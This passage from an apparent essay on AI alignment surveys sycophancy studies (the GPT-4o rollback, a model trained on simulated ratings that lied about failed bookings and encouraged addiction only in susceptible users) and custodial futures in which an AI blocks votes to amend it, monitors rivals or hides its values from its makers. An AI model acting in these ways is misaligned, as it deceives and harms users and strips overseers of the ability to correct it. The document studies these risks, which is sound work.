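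An AI could get around this by dividing a large change into small ones. Suppose Mira will accept any shift of up to 0.1 on the same scale, and is always happy with it afterwards. Ten such shifts would take her to the room. She would approve of each one both before and after it, although she would have refused the total change at the start. Her later approval would count for little anyway, because the AI gains by producing it. Letting her original self veto the total change would prevent this, but the same rule would let a prejudiced person's younger self veto becoming tolerant.

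Designers could better check for gradual persuasion by keeping some people outside the AI's influence and comparing them with the rest, much as the experiment on X compared two feeds. If people assigned to the AI steadily came to want things it could provide more easily, but the others did not, designers would have good reason to suspect persuasion. However, the comparison group would have to go without any real help the AI gave, and an AI powerful enough to reshape society would also change the world that group lived in.

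## Engagement and sycophancy as small-scale cases

Social networks and chatbots already learn from what users approve of, so some of the arguments about proxies can be checked against real systems. Clicks, reading time and thumbs-up ratings are proxies for what is good for people. If the arguments are right, a system trained on these proxies should sometimes serve people worse while its scores go up.

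### What Twitter's algorithm amplified

A social network that ranks by engagement predicts how each user will react to a post and puts the posts likely to get the most reaction at the top. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of reaction, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether this ranking gave people what they said they wanted.

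The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets shuffled into one list and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75.

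Participants liked the algorithm's choices slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but its political choices less (by 0.18). Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what people wanted in general and a poor one in politics, where the algorithm favoured tweets that people reacted to but didn't want.

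The obvious remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking the ten tweets each person had rated highest. The selected tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the new list dropped tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A survey answer is also a proxy, and people may ask for a feed that flatters their own camp. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions might do better.

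The study covers reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may fade. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found ranking had no significant effect on hostility between parties after up to three months. The later experiment on X also found no detectable change in how people felt about the other party.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbots trained on approval can become sycophantic, telling users what pleases them instead of what is true or good for them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy also covers models that exploit the quirks of whoever evaluates them. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI ran in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users.

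OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the model became "overly supportive but disingenuous" because OpenAI focused too much on short-term feedback. The fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training and the decision to release.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

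An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer gets 8 from the primary signal and 5 from user ratings, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. If ratings make up a tenth of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 7.7 to 6.3. If they make up four tenths, the flattering answer leads by 7.2 to 6.8. The flattering answer scores higher whenever ratings make up more than a third of the total, even if neither signal has become less accurate.

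OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release checks included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the two groups' feedback and gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions.

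The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It was flattering people, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

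The case fits the theory well, because a measure of approval rose, or at least looked good, while the product got worse. It is less clear how much of this was due to the thumbs data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed the new signal and kept the other changes.

### Training on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses a controlled experiment to isolate the effect of user ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its makers had already trained to be safe. It talked to users played by other language models, which rated its answers good or bad. The researchers then trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, and repeated both steps until its ratings stopped rising.

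The experiments covered four situations. In the first, people told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and rated it well if it supported them, so the model learned to encourage them. In the second, the model had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and it learned to claim that the booking had gone through because users couldn't see the failure. In the third, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and the model learned to leave out the risks. In the fourth, users asked about politics, and the model learned to agree with them however extreme their views were. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training.

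Realistically, not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy case with only 2 per cent of users responding this way. Background notes suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. The model learned to encourage the addictions of the susceptible 2 per cent and to give everyone else proper advice. It did not need to be told outright that some users were gullible.

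An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are 98 independent users and 2 susceptible ones. Independent users approve of sound advice 90 per cent of the time and of harmful encouragement 20 per cent of the time. For susceptible users, the rates are reversed.

| What the model does | Approvals from 98 independent users | Approvals from 2 susceptible users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
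| Gives everyone sound advice | 88.2 | 0.4 | 88.6 |
| Encourages everyone | 19.6 | 1.8 | 21.4 |
| Encourages only the susceptible | 88.2 | 1.8 | 90.0 |

A model that had to treat everyone alike would give sound advice, because it would lose most of its approval by harming everyone. Once it can tell users apart, it gains a little approval by harming two of them. A random sample of 20 conversations would have about a one in three chance of including a harmful one.

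Standard tests also failed to detect the harmful behaviour. After training with users of whom 2 per cent were susceptible, the model scored about the same on published tests of sycophancy and toxicity as before. Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the problem by adding ordinary safety examples to the training. These examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy case, even when they made up three quarters of the data.

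A second remedy, which often helped, used another model to find harmful conversations and remove them from the training data. In the booking case, this filtering stopped the model from lying about tickets, but the model then learned to talk people out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to flag. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The researchers also let a trained model write private notes before it answered. In these notes, the model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This resembles the misguided care of a near miss, though a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer. Williams and colleagues suggest that the model might have absorbed the excuses it had learned to give users.

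All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. They describe one of the four situations, the advice about trying something harmful, as unrealistic. They found similar effects in Google's Gemma 2 models, up to a version with 27 billion parameters, so the results do not depend on one model. The experiment shows that a model trained on ratings will learn to find users who reward harm, if such users exist and the model can recognise them. It does not show how many real users would reward harm.

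### Flattering advice and real quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared advice about personal conflicts from 11 language models with people's answers to similar questions. The models endorsed the user's actions 49 per cent more often than the people did.

One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 per cent of the time. The Decoder describes a case in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

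The 51 per cent figure should be read with care because Cheng and colleagues chose only posts in which the forum had blamed the user. The human rate of agreement was therefore zero by design, and a model that made random mistakes would also have looked sycophantic. The forum can also misjudge disputes. But models also endorsed 47 per cent of statements describing harmful acts such as deception and forgery, counting only answers that took an explicit side.

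Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured how such advice affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends. The table compares those who received flattering replies with those who did not.

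| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Neither a colder tone nor the label significantly changed these effects, so telling users they are talking to a machine is unlikely to protect them.

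Participants also preferred the flattering AI. The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which has the same title and covers two of the experiments, reports that participants rated its replies 9 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again for similar questions. They trusted it more too, and some praised it as objective or free from bias.

The design of the live chat probably exaggerates the effect. The flattering chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other was told to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The gap between them is partly due to people being scolded, and few people would want to return to a chatbot that always took the other side. Comparing the flattering chatbot with a balanced one would better show the effect in ordinary use. The study also measured what people said they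 intended to do straight after the conversation, and some of them may have apologised later anyway.

### What happens in ordinary conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of everyday use. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and their team examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They used other Claude models to sort the conversations, so that researchers did not have to read private messages.

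The researchers looked for three ways a chatbot might leave people less in charge of their lives: confirming false beliefs, making moral judgements on their behalf, or taking over personal decisions and actions. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, they mostly measured the potential for each problem rather than the harm itself.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting what the user believed, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Moderate or severe problems of any of the three types appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software.

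In some of the worst conversations, Claude told people that ordinary coincidences proved a conspiracy against them. In others, it wrote users' romantic messages in full, including the emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. The researchers' summary includes the phrase "it wasn't me", and some people regretted such messages as soon as they had sent them.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three problems, conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

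The researchers then looked at conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings. Ratings were far below average when users had acted against their own values or accepted a judgement that was not really theirs. These low ratings are partly a result of the method, because regret was one of the signs used to identify these cases, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to rate it highly. But the difference also makes sense, because someone who sends an embarrassing message soon realises it was a mistake, while someone who believes in an imaginary plot has no reason to complain about the chatbot that confirmed it.

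Users rate whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better answer. Training also does not necessarily make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts that invited the model to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and scored them with Anthropic's reward model. Choosing the highest-scoring answers barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. The reward model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may have offset some of what users like in the short term, but it still gave little protection against disempowerment.

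The same study covers people who treat Claude as a companion. Among those with a moderate or severe attachment, Claude's most common roles were substitute therapist and romantic partner. Some users kept files to preserve their partner's identity from one conversation to the next, and were distressed by conversation limits or the thought of losing the connection. About a quarter of people who relied heavily on Claude seemed to have no working support from other people. Signs of actual harm were more common among people with stronger attachments.

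These figures cannot show whether companion use makes people lonely or dependent. Lonely people may be more likely to look for a companion, and for some of them a chatbot may be better than nothing. Single transcripts also leave out the rest of a person's life. To separate cause from effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to more or less companion use, follow them for months, and measure their well-being separately from how much they liked the chatbot.

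### Rates in 2026

Most of these measurements describe models that companies have since replaced. Cheng and colleagues published in March 2026 but tested their 11 models between March and August 2025. GPT-4o received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, gives more recent figures. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, gave only deserved praise and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations where people sought personal guidance. The rate was 25 per cent for conversations about relationships and 38 per cent for those about spirituality.

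The 9 per cent is much higher than the rates for severe problems in *Who's in Charge?* because it counts any sycophantic behaviour, and only in conversations where people wanted guidance. It isn't comparable with the 51 per cent from the Reddit posts either, so these figures can't be used to tell whether models have improved. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common among rated Claude conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't tell whether the models or the raters had changed. The 2026 figure does show that sycophancy had not disappeared a year after the GPT-4o update, and that it was still concentrated in subjects where answers are hard to check.

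### How far the analogy holds

These cases most closely resemble a near miss in that people can approve of what harms them. This matters most when they don't notice the harm, as with the users who came to believe something false and still gave good ratings. Asking more users, or asking them more often, would not have uncovered the problem. If an AI edited or persuaded people to be content, all of them would be in the same position.

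Targeting could also carry over to more powerful systems and might get worse, even if those systems wish no one ill. A model that knows more about each person can find more of the cases in which harming them is rewarded, and if those cases are rare, they will barely change the average score. The booking experiment suggests that repairs can also fail, since training produced a less obvious trick once the filter had removed the lie.

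The comparison has limits. Twitter users could switch to the chronological feed, and people who dislike a chatbot can stop using it. They are less likely to do so when the product pleases them, as the greater willingness to return to the flattering AI suggests. But even a devoted user has friends, doctors and newspapers that the chatbot doesn't control. In a permanent near miss, there might be nobody outside the system to point out the problem.

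The systems are also weak. A feed can only choose among posts that people have written, and a chatbot's advice has no effect until somebody takes it. Williams and colleagues tried to train their model over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce more harm than training over one or two steps. The theorems about proxies concern systems that push a measure as far as it will go, and no system on the market comes close to doing that. The modest harm so far is therefore little reassurance about a much stronger optimiser, but it isn't evidence of a coming catastrophe either.

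It is also doubtful that these systems have the lasting goal that the near-miss stories assume. Twitter's algorithm predicted reactions, and the company decided to rank by them. A sycophantic chatbot might be aiming at approval, or it might just have learned a habit of agreeing. Researchers could test this by telling the model that a particular user hates flattery and marks it down. A model aiming at approval would become blunt, while one with only a habit would keep agreeing. The targeting experiment suggests that the model was aiming at approval, because it changed its advice to suit whoever was rating it. But it might have learned a separate habit for each type of user, and there was no sign that it tried to win approval outside the conversation or to protect its own training.

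The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update is a limited precedent for correcting a misaligned AI. OpenAI reversed its mistake within days because it still had the old version, could see signs of trouble that the user tests had missed, and faced no resistance from the model. An AI that valued approval for its own sake, and understood that its makers planned to remove that value, would have a reason to hide it from them. Even with GPT-4o, restoring the old version did not undo the effects of advice people had already followed.

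## Humans kept safe but without power

OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update because it still controlled the model. A custodial outcome is a future in which humans no longer have that kind of control. They are alive, safe and well supplied, but they cannot change the terms on which they live. This doesn't require drugging or editing them. They might have long lives and many friends, and decide freely about everything except those terms.

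### An AI that ranks safety above choice

Humans could end up safe but powerless if designers told an AI to protect lives first and respect wishes second. Suppose one in every 10 million sea swims ends in a death. If no amount of enjoyment can outweigh a death, the AI would close the beaches, and it would ban motorcycles and mountaineering for the same reason. People could still choose their books, their clothes and most of their company. The robots in Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids* have a similar mission.

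The designers might instead have the AI give a definite weight to people's freedom to choose. An AI that valued each swim at more than a ten-millionth of a life would leave the beaches open, and it could allow similar freedom in the rest of daily life. It might still refuse to let people alter or replace it, even though that choice would let them revise everything else, because a bad replacement could harm everyone at once. If it saw a 1 per cent chance that a vote to change it would end in the deaths of all 8 billion people, it would treat the vote as an expected 80 million deaths. It would then have a reason to prevent the vote and to watch anyone who might be building a rival.

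This reasoning assumes that the AI trusts its own judgement. An AI that thought it might be badly wrong about what people need could regard the vote as a safety measure.

### Humans as a small, cheap good

Another AI might care mostly about other things and slightly about people. It could leave them the Earth, or part of it, as a reserve, since people would use only a sliver of the resources available to an AI that had spread through space. This AI would have no need to restrict daily life, for example by closing beaches. People on the reserve could elect their own parliament and even ruin their own farmland. But they could not enlarge the reserve or build an AI to rival the one that controlled everything else. The ban on rivals would make the outcome permanent, because a new AI is about the only thing people could make that would threaten the existing AI's plans.

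Humans would have more day-to-day freedom than under a safety-first AI, but less assurance that it would last. If the AI that owned the land found another use for it, its mild liking for humans might not be enough to protect them, and they would have nothing to bargain with.

### A handover that nobody chose

People could also lose power without any AI trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because none of them can run without human work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national output has gone to pay for labour for over a century. These figures are measured, but the rest of the argument is a projection of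 what would happen if AI did the work.

Each step makes sense to whoever takes it. A company that lets AI make its decisions outcompetes one that waits for human approval. Governments automate because their rivals do, and students stop training for jobs they expect to disappear. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and collapse only later, so workers might get little warning.

This could weaken citizens. Suppose people pay 90 of a state's 100 units of revenue and AI companies pay the other 10. A tax strike by the people would cost the state 90 per cent of its income, so it would concede almost anything to avoid one. If the AI companies' payments grow to 1,710 while people still pay 90, the same strike would cost the state only 5 per cent. People would be no poorer, but the government could ignore them.

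Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is a partial counterexample, with a great deal of oil and a healthy democracy, but it was democratic before it found the oil, and Norwegians still work and pay tax. Governments have also needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. An automated force would remove that check, and better surveillance might let a government prevent protests.

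In the milder version of this future, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever. They still vote, own property and make art, but they have little influence over society's direction. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better tools than ever for making and sharing traditional art but are marginal within the states around them. In the harsher version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. People are then no longer kept safe, and Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction.

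Reversing the handover would be hard because the obvious remedies create new problems. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people regain their spending power but depend on the state for it, which gives the state power over them. A country that slows down alone may fall behind the others. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

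Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out conflict. He argues that they describe feedback that makes the problem worse but ignore feedback that could slow it, such as people noticing what is happening and organising against it. Societies have often changed course in response to what they expected a technology to do. Some organised opposition already exists. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that 400 scientists have called for a global body to contain AI. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth loss of human power seem less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that strikes and protests lose their force as AI takes over human work, the outcome depends heavily on how early people act.

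### What ants would get from faithful humans

Even an AI that did exactly as it was told might leave people stuck. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer supposes that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and looks for instructions that would turn out well by the ants' standards. He does this through seven short memoirs by ant-aligned humans, each describing a different arrangement.

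| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Help with tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges | Disease destroys colonies, and the humans have no science to explain it |
| Seek the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| Study freely, but help only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus while the colonies collapse |
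| Inform the ants, but never intervene | The ants learn where food is, but cannot grasp infection |
| Take only actions that ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away, but cannot use an antifungal |
| Do anything except alter the ants' way of life | They colonise other planets to protect ants that never leave Earth |
| Do what ants would want if they understood more | A council with many rival theories puts ants on very fast spaceships |

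The sixth arrangement is the closest to custody. The humans treat the Ant Hill as a "sacred concept" that nobody may modify. They guard against new diseases, begin to deal with meteorites and work on moving the Earth to safety as the sun changes. The ants are very safe, but they will never live anywhere else or in any other kind of ant hill. Conitzer suggests that they might have liked to spread to other planets, even if that required slightly modified hills. The ants are confined because the humans have followed their instructions faithfully. An AI that treated today's families or nations as sacred could confine people in the same way.

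Looser instructions create a different problem. The humans in the seventh memoir are free to work out what ants would want, but the ants cannot tell whether the council has got it right. A guardian is useful because it can do things that those it protects can't, but this may also leave them unable to judge its work.

People might not be so far behind AI, since they have language and can build on what earlier generations learned. Conitzer considers that an AI might be only somewhat cleverer than humans, who could then still weigh in on decisions with effort and help. He sees no reason to be confident of this, and notes that even quantum physics seems close to the limit of what people can grasp. He also allows that some arrangements that keep humans safe but without power may be "not that bad", if people can settle for less than the universe offers.

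### The kind master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to object to custody even if the guardian never does anything unwelcome. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as the absence of domination. One agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not it ever does. A slave with a kind master may go wherever she likes all her life, but only because he lets her. Pettit later used the example of Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Her husband indulges her, but law and custom allow him to overrule her whenever he wants.

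For Pettit, a law that citizens can contest and change may restrict them without dominating them. On his account, a benevolent AI is a problem because people have no control over its benevolence.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If the master will almost certainly never interfere, the slave has lost little freedom. An AI with stable goals might be far more predictable than any human master, which would strengthen this reply. Pettit can answer that people who depend on someone's goodwill learn to flatter and to censor themselves. That would matter under an AI that treated people better when they pleased it, but much less under one that looked after everyone regardless.

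Pettit's account applies less well to the gradual handover, because domination requires an agent who dominates. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people could be just as powerless under markets and bureaucracies that nobody directs.

### Enfeeblement and uncorrected mistakes

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) warns that even an AI that obeys every order could leave later generations unable to run civilisation without it. Until now, each generation has had to learn how, because the knowledge would otherwise have died out. If machines can do the work, people lose the main reason to learn. Russell calls this enfeeblement and thinks the remedy is more cultural than technical, since people would have to keep valuing competence after they no longer needed it.

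People without power or skill also cannot correct the guardian's mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the guardian has a 1 per cent chance each year of making a disastrous and permanent mistake. The chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. If people could catch nine in ten of these mistakes in time, the annual risk would fall to 0.1 per cent and the risk over a century to about 10 per cent.

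People with that much power could also cause disasters. In this example, letting them correct the AI makes everyone safer only if their own errors add less than 0.9 percentage points to the annual risk. A defender of custody could argue that humans might well exceed that, since they have nuclear weapons. Nobody knows either figure, but the AI's error rate would be especially hard for people in its care to estimate.

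### In defence of custody

Powerlessness is already common. One vote almost never decides a national election, and most people live under constitutions written before they were born. Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that would abandon its protection of human dignity or its basic democratic principles, and few Germans feel captive because of it.

People who cannot change an institution alone can often change it together. Germans could replace the Basic Law, for example, because its final article allows for a new constitution freely adopted by the German people. Under custody, even all of humanity acting together could not change the arrangement.

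Children show that a person can live well under someone else's authority. Many are happy even though they have little say over where they live or what they eat. But their parents' authority ends when the children grow up, and outsiders can step in if the parents are cruel.

Pets are a closer match because they never outgrow being looked after. A dog may enjoy food, safety and affection while its owner decides whether it breeds and sometimes when it dies. If pleasure is all that matters, its lack of power may do it no harm. But affection hasn't always protected dogs. People have bred some with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe, partly because they find the faces appealing. Unlike dogs, humans can understand what they have lost, at least until a generation grows up that has never known anything else.

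Most people would probably prefer comfortable custody to extinction. That preference is a good reason to accept custody if those are the only options, but not to aim for it while better ones remain.

### Hinton's AI mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has proposed a form of custody as the best available outcome. He told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that any smart AI agent would soon acquire two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control, and that attempts to keep it submissive would fail. Harrison Dupré recounts in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity* that Hinton could think of only one case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wanted developers to give AI maternal instincts, though according to Entrepreneur he did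 not know how to do this technically.

Harrison Dupré objects that the science behind the maternal instinct is doubtful, since many mothers don't bond with their babies immediately but learn to care for them over time. This weakens the idea that engineers could copy a ready-made instinct, but learned care might be a better model for a system that acquires its aims through training. The philosopher Paul Thagard objects, and TechCentral.ie (2026) agrees, that human care depends on a chemistry and physiology that computers lack. A machine could only simulate care, and might stop when its incentives changed. But people's safety would depend on how the AI behaved, and Thagard's objection leaves open whether a machine without hormones could have a lasting goal of protecting them.

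Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Geoffrey Hinton's "maternal instincts" proposal a simplified version of his own. In a post quoted by TechSpot, he proposed hardwiring AI systems so that they can only work towards objectives people give them, within guardrails. His guardrails include empathy, but also submission to humans, which Hinton thinks will fail. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejected the framing. She told CNN, in a report carried by ABC17 News, that nobody should have to give up their dignity, and called for AI that preserves human agency.

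Hinton has since been more explicit that the AI would be in charge. TechCentral.ie quotes him saying "an assistant is someone you can fire" but "you can't fire your mother". At a Toronto conference in 2026, he showed a slide saying the AI should want humans to realise "their full but rather limited potential", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. He added that only caring AIs would protect people from rogue ones. He has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence, and described the maternal idea as "the best I can do here, so far".

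In October 2026, at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, Geoffrey Hinton addressed the danger that an AI might rewrite its own code. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports his argument that a mother may want to sleep when her baby cries, but would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. Like Bostrom's argument about goals, this reasoning also applies to flawed instincts, so an AI that was a little too protective would want to stay that way. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable method for making a superintelligent system put human safety first.

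The comparison also uses the word "control" loosely. A crying baby can get its mother out of bed, but it has no say in where the family lives or how she brings it up, and its influence depends on her continuing to care. Human mothers usually expect their children to become independent, but an AI that thought humans had already reached their limited potential would have no reason to expect the same of them.

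### Exit, veto and the power to amend

In many legal systems, a court can review a guardian's conduct, replace the guardian or end the arrangement. No court could enforce its rulings against an AI more powerful than every human institution, so people would need some other way to hold it to account.

One safeguard is the right to leave the AI's care. People who leave would need somewhere to go that the AI does not run, with enough land, energy and skilled people for a decent life. An AI that put safety first would resist, because people outside its care would die sooner. On a reserve, the right would be of little use, since the AI would own everything beyond the boundary.

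A veto would let people stay and block the AI's new plans, but it would do nothing about harmful policies already in force. Designers could extend it by making each of the AI's powers expire after, say, 20 years unless people renewed it. People would also have to understand what they were voting on, or they might block something that would help them, as ants with a veto over anything unfamiliar would have blocked the antifungal.

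The power to amend the AI's goals and rules matters most, because people who have it can also create a right of exit or a veto. It is also the most dangerous power, because a panicked majority might switch off the AI's defences against hostile systems or turn the AI against a minority. Requiring two votes several years apart would reduce the risk of losing the defences, and protecting some basic rights from amendment would reduce the risk to minorities. The delay between votes would offer less protection against an AI that could spend those years persuading people to vote its way.

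If the AI could cancel any of these rights, people would still depend on its goodwill, as Nora depends on her husband's. They would need leverage of their own, such as control of equipment that the AI needs to run and could not quickly replace. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several ways to preserve human influence before people become that dependent, including limits on what AIs may own, AI delegates that argue for people's interests, and regular measurement of how many major corporate decisions AI makes. They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries would gain by evading them.

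People would also have to keep the skills that Russell fears they will lose. If nobody could draft an amendment or check its effects without the AI's help, the AI would largely decide the amendment's content. Communities could practise by running their own power supply, hospitals and courts without AI for a few months at a time. Practice on small amendments would be weaker evidence of human control, since the AI might accept those and still resist any that threatened its main goals.

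## Fiction about stifling benevolent machines

Novelists were describing custodial outcomes long before anyone studied AI alignment. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground in single rooms while a worldwide Machine brings them food, music and conversation. They die when it breaks down, because nobody remembers how to repair it. The rulers of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) are human, but they keep everyone content with conditioning and a drug called soma, and a man raised outside the system claims the right to be unhappy. Unlike these two stories, Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" has a plot that depends on how machines interpret an instruction, and it is still one of the most thorough treatments of the idea.

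### "With Folded Hands"

The story appeared in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*. Its main character, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in a small town. One afternoon he finds a new showroom run entirely by small black robots called humanoids. A sign in the window gives their Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm."

The humanoids take over the town without violence. They offer every household a free trial, then ask people to sign over their property in return for permanent service. One of Underhill's salesmen resigns because his humanoid says he no longer has to work. The bank refuses Underhill another loan. When he finds a humanoid in his kitchen and orders it out, it replies that his wife accepted the trial and only she can end it. Soon the humanoids rebuild his house with doors he can't open himself. He asks for doorknobs so he can at least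 get into the bathroom alone, and a humanoid tells him that human beings don't need to open doors.

Underhill learns what will happen next from his wife's lodger, a ragged old man called Sledge who invented the humanoids. In the text that Sam Moskowitz (1966) reprinted in *Doorway Into Time*, Sledge describes planets where the humanoids have finished their work. They have banned most active sports as too dangerous, and science because laboratories can produce dangerous things. They ration alcohol, supervise sex and keep anything lethal out of reach, since suicide would violate the Directive. People who are still unhappy get brain surgery, drugs or hypnosis. Sledge discovered this after a man crossed burning lava fields to shoot him. When Sledge next saw him, the man was grinning in a hospital bed, had forgotten the attack, and kept whispering that he liked the humanoids.

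William Stoddard's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”* describes science fiction as a kind of dialogue in which authors comment on earlier stories. Williamson's Prime Directive can be read beside Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, published five years earlier. Asimov's laws rank preventing harm above obedience. The Directive lists serving, obeying and guarding without ranking them, but the humanoids behave as if guarding came first, which explains their bans. Their use of surgery follows from counting unhappiness as a harm, although the Directive doesn't mention happiness.

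Sledge calls the result "utter futility" and thinks it worse than war, crime or death. He wanted people to be free to work, play, risk their lives and take the consequences. He explains the futility partly by saying that nobody enjoys chess or singing once a machine does it better. That has turned out to be doubtful, since computers have beaten the best human chess players for decades and people still love the game. His stronger reasons are that the humanoids forbid many of the things people might want to do, and that nothing they still allow has any consequences.

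### Why Sledge could not undo it

Sledge had good reason to make the Directive unchangeable. His discoveries in physics had led to weapons that devastated his planet in less than a year. Afterwards, politicians and military adventurers wanted unrestricted robots so that they could loot other planets. Robots that simply obeyed orders would have helped them, so Sledge ran all the humanoids from one central brain and designed it to resist human interference.

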